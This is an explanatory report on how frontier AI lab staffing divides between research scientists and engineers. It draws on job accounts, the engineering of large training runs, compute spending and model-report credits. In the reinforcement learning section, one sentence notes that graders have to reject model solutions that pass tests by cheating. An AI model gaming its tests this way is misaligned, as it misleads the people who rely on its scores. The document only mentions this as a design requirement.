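# The shift from research scientists to engineers in the staffing of frontier AI labs

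## What did research scientists and engineers each do at AI labs before large models?

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Their research scientists propose and test new methods, while engineers build and run the software and machines that the tests need. As models grew, many people in the field came to say that staffing had shifted toward engineers. Whether they are right affects how many "researchers" a lab can be said to have and which parts of its work AI might take over first. Judging the claim requires knowing how labs divided the work in the 2010s, when one or two people with a few graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) could still produce a leading result.

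### The stages of a model's life

Frontier labs make models, which are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function, and in these models it has billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Staff start by gathering text, code and images from the web, licensed collections and people they pay to write examples. They then remove duplicates and junk.

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The network predicts the next fragment of a text, and software compares the prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A large training run repeats this over trillions of fragments, for weeks or months, on thousands of chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, staff address this by training the model further on sample answers, people's ratings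 of its answers, and tasks such as math problems where a program can check the result.

Evaluation measures what the model can do and whether it behaves safely. Labs do it throughout training and at the end. Deployment puts the model on servers where customers can use it, and requires more work on speed, cost and misuse.

In a typical research project of the 2010s, a team trained a network on a public dataset, compared its score with earlier published scores and wrote a paper. Nobody had to collect a large part of the web or serve millions of users, which is one reason such a small team could do the work.

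### An ordinary week in each job

A research scientist is someone a lab hires mainly to propose and test new methods. Jan Leike held that job at DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, when he described his days to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. He read new papers, attended meetings, talked to other researchers about their work, thought about which problem to pursue next, and checked in with research engineers on what they were building. He said a researcher had to be able to code, but "you don't necessarily end up coding so much". Some scientists at DeepMind worked differently. In *Applying for technical roles*, a later account by Behbahani, Parkyn and Rosca, Feryal Behbahani listed coding alongside thinking, reading and discussion as part of a research scientist's work.

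Research engineers build and run the software and experiments that research needs. In *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Daniel Ziegler, who had joined OpenAI's safety team about four months earlier, said he spent about ten hours a day in the office, mostly working on code. He wrote machine learning programs in Python, launched many experiments with different settings, read the results, fixed bugs and tried again. He liked to keep two projects going so that he could program one while the other's experiments ran. The scientists on the team set the general direction, but Ziegler often chose the next experiment himself.

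Infrastructure engineers maintain the computing clusters, the networks, and the software that starts jobs and keeps them running. An OpenAI engineer, who mentioned that he had no PhD in math, described the layers of OpenAI's system in the Datadog talk *Scaling AI Infrastructure at OpenAI* (2019). A researcher's own training code was at the top, followed by public software libraries, OpenAI's in-house tools for launching experiments, and the rented or owned machines. The infrastructure team helped with, debugged or managed nearly all of it. When OpenAI's project to play the video game Dota 2 moved from one cloud provider to another, the team increased the project's processor cores from 60,000 to 128,000, and the researchers barely had to change anything.

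### One idea, from proposal to large run

OpenAI's *Infrastructure for deep learning* (2016) is a good record of who did what because it follows a single idea through all its steps. The idea concerned generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs. In a known fault called "collapse", the generator produced the same realistic image again and again, which a discriminator that looked at one image at a time could not detect.

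Tim Salimans proposed showing the discriminator a whole batch of images at once, so that it could detect when the generator's images were too similar and the training signal would push the generator toward variety. He wrote a small version and tried it on two standard collections of tiny images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals). OpenAI explained that at this stage a researcher wants to run many rough experiments and ideally see a result in under an hour. After some quick revisions, the generated CIFAR-10 images were about the best the lab had seen.

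Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced adversarial networks two years before, then enlarged the model for ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, and split the computation across several GPUs. Each attempt took many days, so he kept careful notes on every one. The images were good but not as good as OpenAI had hoped, and the lab could not work out why.

Both men were researchers with doctorates, and between them they proposed the idea, wrote the code, and carried out both the small test and the large run. Engineers supported this work by running the cluster and writing a tool that added cloud machines when jobs piled up and removed them afterwards. Demand could jump quickly. Over a few weeks, one experiment at OpenAI went from a single GPU to 60 and then to nearly 1,600. Two of the lab's founders and their co-authors wrote in the post that "the quality of a group's infrastructure is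 a multiplier on progress".

Two years later OpenAI's safety team split the same steps differently. Ziegler, its first research engineer, told Wiblin and Harris that he took over work directly from people with "Research Scientist" in their title. He built and tested the prototypes, which gave Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving more time to work on the concepts. In this arrangement the scientist proposes ideas, the research engineer codes and runs the small tests, and the infrastructure engineers keep the cluster running. A large run needs all of them, partly because big training jobs often break.

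### How labs divided the work in the 2010s

Most teams were tiny. Ziegler said that many of the safety team's projects had belonged to one researcher, "or maybe one researcher and a half", and that a group of about four working on language was new. OpenAI's Dota 2 and robotics projects were exceptions, with large engineering teams well before language models became the lab's main business.

Papers were a research group's main visible output. Google offered research scientists in its AI division the freedom to set their own research agenda and expected them to keep publishing, according to an undated job advertisement. The company published 13 papers in 2003 and 279 in 2011, according to Spector, Norvig and Petrov (2012), all at Google, in *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research*. They acknowledged that people still sometimes criticized the company for publishing too little, and they also counted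 open-source software and working products as research results.

The clearest difference between the two jobs was the doctorate. Leike called a PhD "usually the requirement" for a researcher, with some exceptions such as Google's one-year residency program, and said that research engineers did not strictly need one. DeepMind's *Research Engineer* advertisement, probably from about 2018, required at least a bachelor's degree and listed "software design and programming support to research projects" as the first duty. Its *Research Scientist* advertisement, from about 2021, required a PhD or equivalent practical experience and listed a publication record as an advantage. *Quick facts on the Google Brain AMA* (2016), a blogger's tally after a public question-and-answer session, reported that 78 percent of staff at Google Brain, Google's other deep learning group at the time, had doctorates. That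 count probably covers the people who took part in the session, and it mixes scientists with engineers.

Labs also hired scientists and engineers separately. Matthew Lai, a research engineer at DeepMind, wrote that the lab recruited research scientists, research engineers and pure software engineers, according to Business Insider's *Here's what it takes to work at Google DeepMind* (about 2016). Google advertised for a "Research Software Engineer" at Google Brain, a job between software engineer and research scientist that involved turning the scientists' ideas into code.

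There is less evidence on promotion. Google had separate career ladders, each with its own ranks, and research scientist was a distinct role, according to Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Google's Software Engineering Organization*, a summary of a 2017 review by a former Google engineer. Moving between ladders could be hard. eFinancialCareers (2018) quoted a Google employee who could not move from the business ladder to the engineering one, though that is different from moving from engineer to scientist. Accounts from DeepMind staff describe separate hiring but don't mention promotion, so separate ladders there are only a reasonable guess.

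Engineering carried less prestige in parts of the research world. Catherine Olsson, then at OpenAI, gave a talk to other research groups about when they might need engineers. The talk, *Engineering at OpenAI* (Olsson, 2017), listed reasons a researcher might not attempt a great experiment. One was that the hard part was implementation, which it described as "unglamorous, career dead-end". OpenAI was advertising itself as a place where that work was valued.

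The titles also described the work only loosely. At Google the title depended on the field. A Google insider said in *A Tale of Two Research Philosophies* (2013) that someone in core search or distributed systems would be a software engineer "even if you're a Nobel Prize-winning professor". Spector and colleagues wrote that the company blurred the line between research and engineering on purpose. Often a single team explored an idea, wrote the production software and then helped operate the service, and some of Google's most influential papers came from engineering teams that had run into a new problem at large scale. Olsson, who had moved to Google Brain by 2018, said that a person's title was often "just an approximation to what your strengths are when entering". Behbahani and colleagues noted that research engineers at DeepMind often led projects, and gave the game-playing program AlphaZero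 as an example.

Ziegler estimated that perhaps 75 percent of a machine learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's: implementing models, running experiments, tuning and fixing bugs. The rest was keeping up with the literature and coming up with new directions. This was one engineer's guess about a field he had just entered, and Leike's week at DeepMind does not fit it well. Still, it suggests that the work was not cleanly split between scientists who had the ideas and engineers who wrote the code.

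### Three claims in one phrase

Piskala (2026), in *The AI Roles Continuum*, argues that large models have "collapsed the once-clear divide" between research and engineering. The older accounts suggest the divide was clear in degrees and hiring but much less clear in daily work. A "shift toward engineers" could mean that more people hold engineering jobs, that the same people spend more of their time on engineering, or that labs have changed the job labels.

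Suppose a lab has 60 research scientists, who spend half their time on engineering, and 40 engineers, who spend all of theirs on it. If everyone works the same hours, engineering would take up 70% of their combined time, even though only 40% of them are engineers.

| What the lab does | Engineers' share of staff | Engineering's share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | 70% |
| Hires 100 more engineers | 70% | 85% |
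| Hires nobody, but its scientists now spend three quarters of their time on engineering | 40% | 85% |
| Gives everyone the same title | Impossible to tell from titles | 70% |

Supporting a claim that jobs have changed requires counts of staff by type of work from at least two dates. No lab is known to publish these counts, so outsiders have to rely on substitutes such as credits in technical reports, job openings and visa filings. Piskala's case rests mostly on job descriptions, which can't replace the counts because they show what labs want from a new hire but not how many people they hire.

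Testing whether staff now spend their time differently requires records of their weeks, or at least accounts from the same kind of worker years apart. If Ziegler's figure of 75 percent was right for scientists in 2018, the engineering share of their work could grow by a third at most. Job advertisements show little change. Google DeepMind's 2026 advertisement for *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning* asks for peer-reviewed publications and "strong implementation ability", but the one from about 2021 already stated that scientists would "design, implement and evaluate" models. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, provides better evidence of change. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, his team used to lack good approaches, but its main difficulty now is fitting known ones into Gemini, Google's main model, which raises its need for software engineers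 relative to machine learning researchers. This is only one team, and it could meet that need by hiring engineers as easily as by changing how existing staff spend their time.

To support a claim about labels, it is enough to know when job titles changed, which is fairly easy to find out because several labs now call both researchers and engineers "member of technical staff". But the work can also differ while the title stays the same, so a count by title can include people among the scientists who mainly do engineering. Piskala cites a research scientist at Meta who went through what was essentially a software engineer's interview and took a job that consisted mainly of writing backend software and tools.

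## Why does training large models take so much engineering?

When Ian Goodfellow enlarged OpenAI's image generator in 2016, he split the work across several GPUs himself. By 2024, Meta had trained the largest of its Llama 3 language models on up to 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the run and is still one of the most detailed public accounts of training at that scale. Companies have since built clusters of 100,000 or more chips, where engineers face mostly the same problems, but more severe.

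### Why one chip is not enough

The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, and each of Meta's chips had 80 gigabytes of memory. Training also needs a gradient for every parameter, which is a number the software uses to adjust that parameter and reduce the error. Adam, the usual training algorithm, also keeps two running averages of past gradients for each parameter. If each of these three numbers takes four bytes, the total, including the parameters, is about 5.7 terabytes. That would fill 71 chips, not counting the intermediate results that training also has to store.

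One chip would also be far too slow. The run required 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and each chip performed about 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, a single chip would have needed about 3,000 years, even with unlimited memory. Dividing the work among 16,384 chips cuts the time to 67 days.

### Dividing a model among thousands of chips

Meta's engineers combined several ways of splitting the work. One of them, tensor parallelism, splits the arithmetic inside a layer of the network. A layer mostly multiplies its input by a large table of parameters, so eight chips can each hold an eighth of the table, do their part of the multiplication and combine the results. The chips have to combine results repeatedly in every layer, so Meta kept each group of eight inside one server, where the links are fastest.

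Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a different set of layers, and each group passes its results to the next, as on an assembly line. Data parallelism makes copies of this arrangement and feeds different text to each copy. After every step the copies combine their gradients so they all make the same adjustment.

For most of the run, Meta split each layer 8 ways and the sequence of layers 16 ways, and ran 128 copies of the model, which took 16,384 GPUs (8 × 16 × 128). Late in training, the model had to learn from documents of up to 131,072 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads), so Meta also split each document 16 ways and cut the number of copies to eight.

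The best combination depends on the wiring. In Meta's cluster, chips within a block of 3,072 could all communicate at full speed, but the links between blocks had only a seventh of the capacity. Engineers wrote one program to estimate memory use and another to predict speed, and used both to search for a workable combination. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that messages between buildings in a later Meta cluster take 30 times as long as messages within a rack.

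### Why chips wait for one another

Most large runs are synchronous, which means that no chip can go on to the next step until all of them have finished the current one. Pipelines add a delay of their own. At the start of a step only the first chip in the line has anything to do, and at the end the last chip is still busy after the others have finished. Engineers shorten this wait by cutting each batch of text into small pieces, so that the second chip can work on the first piece while the first chip starts on the next. With p chips in the line, m pieces and v separate blocks of layers on each chip, the ratio of idle time to working time is

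(p − 1) / (v × m)

In Meta's illustrated example, with four chips, two blocks per chip and ten pieces, the ratio is 3/20, or 15 percent. More pieces would lower the ratio, but they can require more memory or a larger batch, and batch size affects how well the model learns.

The first stage of Meta's pipeline used more memory than the others, and the last was the slowest because it also had to calculate the model's output and error. To deal with this scheduling problem, Meta removed one layer of the network from each of these two stages, which slightly changed the model's design.

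A chip that is slow but still working can hold up thousands of others, and the delay tends to look like a slow network connection. Meta's engineers wrote tools that ranked the most suspicious connections, so they usually had to investigate only a few. Their training run's speed also varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because the midday heat affected the chips' clock speeds. When all the chips paused or resumed together, the data center's power draw could change by tens of megawatts.

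Some of these delays can be fixed in two quite different ways. A research engineer quoted by Piskala says the right fix is sometimes better software for exchanging gradients and sometimes a change to the learning method, such as updating the parameters less often and correcting for the effect. Someone who knows only computer systems or only machine learning would have trouble comparing the two.

### How engineers calculate utilization

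Utilization is the share of a cluster's theoretical computing speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. One step of the Llama 3 run used a batch of 16 million tokens and so needed about

6 × 405 billion × 16 million ≈ 3.9 × 10^19 operations

Meta's Nvidia H100 chips have a theoretical peak of about 989 trillion operations a second each at the precision Meta used. At that speed, all 16,384 of them would finish the step in 2.4 seconds. If the step takes 5.9 seconds, utilization is 2.4 divided by 5.9, or 41 percent, which is the figure Meta reported for this stage.

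Utilization had been 43 percent on 8,192 chips. Meta doubled the number of copies of the model without enlarging the total batch, so each copy had half as much text to process per step. Utilization can therefore fall as a cluster grows even if nothing breaks.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reached 55.2 percent with a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper about network faults. Its chips were from an older, slower generation, and slower chips are probably easier to keep busy, so the result doesn't show that ByteDance had better engineers.

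These percentages cover only the time when a cluster is training. Engineers also track effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training rather than crashes and restarts. Meta kept it above 90 percent. Multiplying 0.41 by 0.9 shows that Meta used roughly 37 percent of the chips' theoretical capacity for training over the whole period.

### Checkpoints, restarts and the failure record

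In a synchronous run, one broken chip can stop the whole job. To avoid starting over, the software regularly saves a checkpoint. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training speed, describes a checkpoint as containing the parameters, the optimizer's running averages and the state of the random number generators. After a failure, engineers or software must find the faulty machine, replace it, reconnect all the chips, load the last checkpoint and repeat the lost steps. If the software saves every half hour, a failure loses 15 minutes of work on average.

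Saving the model's progress more often reduces the work lost when a run fails, but it interrupts training more. It also strains the storage system, because thousands of chips write at the same moment. For Llama 3, Meta used a storage system of 7,500 servers that could handle a steady 2 terabytes a second and a peak of 7.

People once did much of this work by hand. Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model it released in 2022, on 992 chips. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports that the run had over 40 interruptions in two weeks. According to the logbook Meta published, engineers restarted the run by hand and replaced faulty hosts (the server machines that hold the chips).

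Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. Of these, 47 were planned, for example to upgrade firmware or change the dataset. Meta traced about 78 percent of the 419 unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Faulty GPUs caused 148, errors in the GPUs' main memory caused 72, and software bugs caused 54. Only three interruptions required significant manual work, and automation handled the rest.

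Over the 54 days, an unexpected interruption came about every 3.1 hours on 16,384 chips. If chips fail independently and at a constant rate, the time between interruptions is inversely proportional to the number of chips, so a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour.

The constant rate is a big assumption. One way to check it is to multiply the number of chips by the hours between interruptions, which gives the chip-hours per interruption. The table gives this number for the runs in the survey, the Llama 3 run, two larger clusters that Salpekar and colleagues describe, and 1,024-chip jobs, based on a figure from Meta cited in *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on handling interruptions.

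| Run | Chips | Reported interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, an open model from 2022 | 384 | 1–2 GPU failures a week | 32,000–65,000 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | More than 40 in two weeks | Under 8,400 |
| Jobs at Meta | 1,024 | One every 7.9 hours | 8,100 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 51,000 |
| Later Meta run | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 83,000 (at eight chips per server) |
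| Meta's largest cluster | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 30,000 |

The counts are not strictly comparable, since the BLOOM figure includes only GPU failures, but the differences are large. Llama 3 ran about six times as long per chip between interruptions as OPT-175B did, so reliability improved even as clusters grew. Meta's largest cluster then had a failure every 18 minutes, while the Llama 3 rate predicts one every 30. New equipment may be part of the reason. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), from a publicly funded language model project in Spain, notes that its brand-new cluster was more likely to contain faulty GPUs.

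### Recovery on larger clusters

Meta achieved 95 to 97 percent effective training time on about 32,000 chips by restarting from checkpoints, but the same approach nearly stopped working at 100,000. Salpekar and colleagues timed each part of a restart. Asking Meta's internal cloud for a new set of machines could take five minutes, so engineers kept spare GPUs ready. Reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

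A restart took up to ten minutes in total. With a failure every 18 minutes, that leaves eight minutes for training, or 44 percent of the time. The real figure would have been lower, because the chips must also repeat steps after each restart.

To solve this, Meta's engineers split the cluster into 10 to 20 groups of thousands of GPUs, each training its own copy of the model. If a chip fails, only its copy restarts, while the others go on training. The returning copy fetches the current parameters from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero for one step, after which all the copies match again. This cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised effective training time to 80 percent.

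The result comes from a single test on 98,000 GPUs, because repeating it would have cost too much. Meta checked whether the method harms the model by extrapolating from experiments on 256 GPUs.

To build this system, engineers had to write their own software for exchanging gradients between copies, because Nvidia's standard library could not add or remove members during a run. They also built a simulator that imitates a huge cluster on ordinary processors. Using it, they found that the procedure for agreeing on which copies were healthy would take nine seconds at full scale, and they cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready.

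ByteDance has also automated recovery. Its system removes suspect machines without waiting to find the exact fault and replaces them with standbys that have already passed their checks. It can also undo recent changes to the training code, which may contain mistakes. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports up to 97 percent effective training time on a 9,600-GPU job that lasted three months. It also reports 38,236 obvious failures in three months. That count presumably covers many jobs, since a single job would have had to fail about every three and a half minutes.

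Some faults still take people a long time to trace. On Meta's 32,000-chip run, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors, including cases in which a chip produced wrong results without reporting a fault. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values.

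Even larger clusters are likely to need new methods again. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that restarts can take up most of the elapsed time on more than 100,000 GPUs. It proposes giving each group of machines some of its neighbors' data, so that training can continue when a machine fails. Its results for up to 600,000 GPUs come from simulation.

### Collecting and cleaning data

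Data also needs engineering because there is too much of it for anyone to read. Programs have to download web pages, separate the text from menus and advertisements, and discard spam. Removing duplicates is hard at this size because a billion documents form about 5 × 10^17 pairs, too many to compare one by one. Engineers instead write programs that give each document a short fingerprint, designed so that similar documents tend to have the same one, and then compare only documents whose fingerprints match.

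A lab also has to decide how much of each kind of text to use. It can't train a full-sized model on every possible mixture, so it tests mixtures on small models and extrapolates. Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters to forecast how its large Llama 3 model would perform, and it chose the data mixture by a similar method. The final run used 3,800 times as much computing as the largest of these tests. During that run, staff added mathematics, non-English text and recent web pages to the mixture, and reduced sources that had turned out to be poor.

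Small decisions about data can save a lot of computation. Meta changed the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so that an average token of English covered 3.94 characters instead of 3.17. The model could then process the same English text in about 20 percent fewer tokens.

Post-training data brought different problems, because models had written most of it. Meta generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and used a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences, to pick the best. Early batches contained too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies, so staff wrote rules to find and reduce them. They also trained a small Llama model to sort the examples by topic and used two automatic methods to score quality. The scores often differed, and Meta kept examples that either method rated highly. It ran six rounds of collecting preferences and training.

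Building the filters is programming, but deciding what makes an example good requires research judgment, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results. A lab could reasonably give this work to either research scientists or engineers.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This takes much more software than training a model to predict the next token. For a programming task, engineers have to supply an environment with a copy of the code to repair, the tools to work on it, and an isolated machine where the model's commands can do no harm. They may need to run thousands of these environments at once. The grader has to accept every correct solution, including ones its author did not think of, and reject solutions that pass the tests by cheating.

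The model also has to produce its attempts quickly, but it writes one token at a time, and long answers use a lot of memory. When Meta generated sample answers for Llama 3, better memory-management software more than doubled the output of the same chips. Meta tried a standard reinforcement learning method for that model but chose a simpler one, which took less computing and gave better results. Labs now rely much more on reinforcement learning, so such efficiency gains affect more of their work.

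A large reinforcement learning job can use separate groups of chips for generating answers, scoring them and training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical tutorial, explains why each group needs its own recovery plan. Machines that generate or score answers have nothing to save and can reload the model and resume within a minute. The training machines need checkpoints, which the tutorial recommends saving every five to ten minutes. Its rule of thumb is one failure every four to eight hours on 512 GPUs, a much higher rate per chip than in any of the pre-training runs in the table.

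Tools for this kind of recovery are recent. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes what it calls the first system to handle machine failures in all of these groups. The system restarts only the part that failed and keeps the model's partly written answers.

### What a 1 percent saving is worth

On a large enough cluster, small efficiency gains save enough money to pay for a lot of engineering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Saving 1 percent of that would be worth about $100 million a quarter. In training, a 1 percent gain means raising utilization only from 41 percent to 41.4 percent.

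Staff cost much less than computing. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the same quarter, or $106,920 per employee per month, according to Kabir (2026), *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. At that average, $100 million would pay for about 310 people for the quarter. An engineer with average pay would cover their cost by cutting the computing bill by about one part in 31,000.

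Better training software alone would not save the full $100 million, because the spending also includes the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that Anthropic pays for the computing even when customers use its models through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google. If training and experiments took half of the total, a 1 percent gain there would be worth about $50 million. Engineers would also have to make the serving software more efficient to save the rest.

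A lab may also be unable to turn the saving into cash because it has already signed contracts for the chips, in which case it gets more computing for the same money. Anthropic had some room to cut, though. It spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on chips rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts, according to a company filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). An efficiency gain could let a lab rent fewer chips this way.

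The bigger weakness is that the same calculation applies to research scientists. A training method that reaches the same capability with 1 percent less computing saves as much as faster software that makes the same cut. Expensive computing is a reason to pay well for anyone who can use it more efficiently. Whether a lab should hire more engineers than scientists depends on which group can find the next saving at lower cost, and the spending figures don't show that.

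### Does more computing require more engineers?

A lab clearly doesn't need to add infrastructure engineers in proportion to its compute spending. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's compute spending rose about 90-fold, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. If the number of infrastructure engineers had to grow at the same rate, a lab with 60 of them in 2023 would now need about 5,400, more than Anthropic's entire staff of about 5,300 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026).

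One reason is that software is easy to reuse. An engineer who speeds up the exchange of gradients does so for every chip in the cluster, whether there are 10,000 or 100,000. Software that recovers automatically from failures also serves the whole cluster. The Llama 3 run used more than 16 times as many chips as the OPT-175B run, yet it needed significant manual work only three times in 54 days.

Labs can also get much of what they need from others. Nvidia and the developers of PyTorch, a free machine learning library, supply software that thousands of organizations use, and cloud providers replace broken machines for many customers at once. But shared tools don't remove all the work. The Salamandra project used Nvidia's training software, but its staff still had to resubmit the job by hand after every interruption. Meta modified Nvidia's communication library for Llama 3 and had to write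 part of its own library for 100,000 chips. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now building up dedicated infrastructure to replace some of its short-term compute. That could bring some of the cloud providers' work back into the lab.

The need for engineers probably depends more on how often a lab tries something new than on how many chips it has. The recovery process that took up 3 to 5 percent of Meta's GPU time at 32,000 chips would have taken up more than half at 100,000. New hardware also brings new faults. Between two versions of Meta's training system, faults in PCIe devices (parts such as storage drives and GPUs that plug into a server's main internal connection) went from negligible to the second most common cause of interruptions, while faults in the GPUs' computing circuits fell from first to fourth. Frontier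 labs keep changing their chips, cluster sizes and training methods. A lab that kept all three the same could probably manage with fewer engineers each year.

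## What do the credits in technical reports show about who builds the models?

AI labs usually publish a technical report with a new model. Many reports list the contributors, and some also describe what each person worked on. These detailed lists are the closest thing to a public record of how a lab divided the work, although each covers a single project and most give tasks instead of job titles.

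### GPT-3: 31 people and their tasks

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters. Its contribution statement names 31 people. Seven of them built the large models, the training infrastructure and the software that split a model across chips. These seven included Daniel Ziegler, a research engineer from OpenAI's safety team, and Dario Amodei, who also designed and led the research.

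Six others tuned OpenAI's clusters to run the largest models. Scott Gray wrote fast GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on each chip. Rewon Child and Mark Chen developed an early version of the model-splitting software. In total, 16 of the 31 people have at least one infrastructure credit.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, credits only two people, Ben Mann and Alec Radford, with preparing the training data. The four people who ran the pre-training experiments were also among the seven who built the models and infrastructure. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and used scaling laws (formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing) to help choose the size of the model and dataset. Most of the others tested the model or studied its biases and possible misuse.

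Piskala cites this paper as one whose key contributors included both engineers and scientists. Readers can't confirm this from its contribution statement, which omits job titles, but the statement shows the same people doing both engineering and research. It also undercounts infrastructure staff, since the acknowledgments thank "the entire OpenAI infrastructure and supercomputing teams" without naming their members.

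### GPT-4: from cluster scaling to "babysitting"

Three years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave several pages to credits, with separate sections for pre-training, vision, evaluation, deployment and other work. The pre-training section alone names 68 people. It starts with 18 leads, whose titles include "throughput lead", "uptime and stability lead" and "hardware correctness lead". Six lists follow, each for one task:

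| Task | Names |
|---|---|
| Data | 36 |
| Training run babysitting | 24 |
| Optimization and architecture | 15 |
| Distributed training infrastructure | 14 |
| Compute cluster scaling | 10 |
| Hardware correctness | 8 |

OpenAI did not define these tasks. Hardware correctness presumably means checking that chips compute correctly. Babysitting presumably means watching a training run and stepping in when it slows down, crashes or stops learning. "Optimization" probably refers to the learning algorithm, because OpenAI pairs it with network design and lists throughput elsewhere.

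### Sorting GPT-4's pre-training credits

The section contains 125 credits, which is more than the number of people, because many appear more than once. Sorting each credit by the task it names, regardless of the person's job, gives an estimate of how much of the work was engineering. The infrastructure category covers building, running and checking the machines and training software. Data covers finding and processing the training material, and methods covers designing the network and the learning algorithm. Credits that mix these categories or are too general to place go under "other".

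Under this rule, babysitting counts as infrastructure, along with cluster scaling, distributed training and hardware correctness. Ten of the 18 leads had infrastructure titles, two led data work and two led optimization. The other four are harder to place. Jakub Pachocki was both overall lead and optimization lead, two people led "architecture & data", and one was "execution lead".

| Kind of work | In the task lists | As leads | Total | Share |
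|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 56 | 10 | 66 | 53% |
| Data | 36 | 2 | 38 | 30% |
| Methods | 15 | 2 | 17 | 14% |
| Other | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3% |
| All credits | 107 | 18 | 125 | 100% |

By this count, infrastructure has almost four times as many credits as methods. The split is similar in the report's vision section, which covers the work of teaching GPT-4 to read images. Excluding leads, that section has 53 credits, of which 30 (57 percent) are for the same four kinds of infrastructure work and 7 (13 percent) are for architecture research.

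The biggest doubt is where to count the babysitting credits. A training run can go wrong because a chip fails or because the learning algorithm makes adjustments that are too large, and diagnosing the second problem takes knowledge of methods. If all 24 babysitting credits were counted under methods, along with Pachocki's lead credit and the two for architecture and data, methods would have 44 credits and infrastructure 42. Which category is largest therefore depends mostly on what OpenAI meant by "babysitting".

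The engineering share of the credits depends even more on whether data work counts as engineering. Adding data to infrastructure gives 104 credits, or 83 percent of the total. Leaving out both data and babysitting gives 42, or 34 percent. Someone could defend either figure.

Counting people instead of credits changes the picture again:

| Kind of work | Credits | People with at least one | People with credits of this kind only |
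|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 66 | 33 | 21 |
| Data | 38 | 36 | 27 |
| Methods | 17 | 15 | 8 |

(The last column excludes the four "other" credits.) Infrastructure has the most credits because the people who worked on it have two infrastructure credits each on average. Shantanu Jain, for example, has a lead credit for infrastructure and appears under distributed training, hardware correctness and babysitting, as well as data. Data has slightly more people than infrastructure, but hardly any of them have more than one data credit.

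Twelve people have credits for more than one kind of work. Seven of them are credited for both methods and infrastructure, out of 15 people with a methods credit. Pachocki, who became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024, is listed under distributed training infrastructure and "babysitting" as well as optimization. Radford, who first showed that language models can learn a task from a few examples in their input, is listed under data. Someone counting by job title might have classed both as scientists and overlooked this work.

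### Later reports name more people and fewer tasks

Google's credits became much less informative between 2023 and 2025. *Gemini* (Anil, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) lists the area that each of 34 leads of the first Gemini models was responsible for. Four led infrastructure and four led "codebase & parallelism", so about a quarter of these leads worked on the machines and training software. Three led data and five led operations.

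*Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025), which covers a later generation of Gemini, reports that over 3,000 people took part, "including researchers, engineers, and operations staff". Its list of contributors is in random order and gives no roles, even for Michael Isard (one of the four infrastructure leads in 2023), Demis Hassabis (who runs Google DeepMind) or Sergey Brin (a co-founder of Google).

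Meta's lists also grew. *Llama 2* (Cucurull, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) listed 68 people by rank, with "science and engineering leadership" at the top and headings such as "core contributors" below it. A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* listed 557 different names, about eight times as many.

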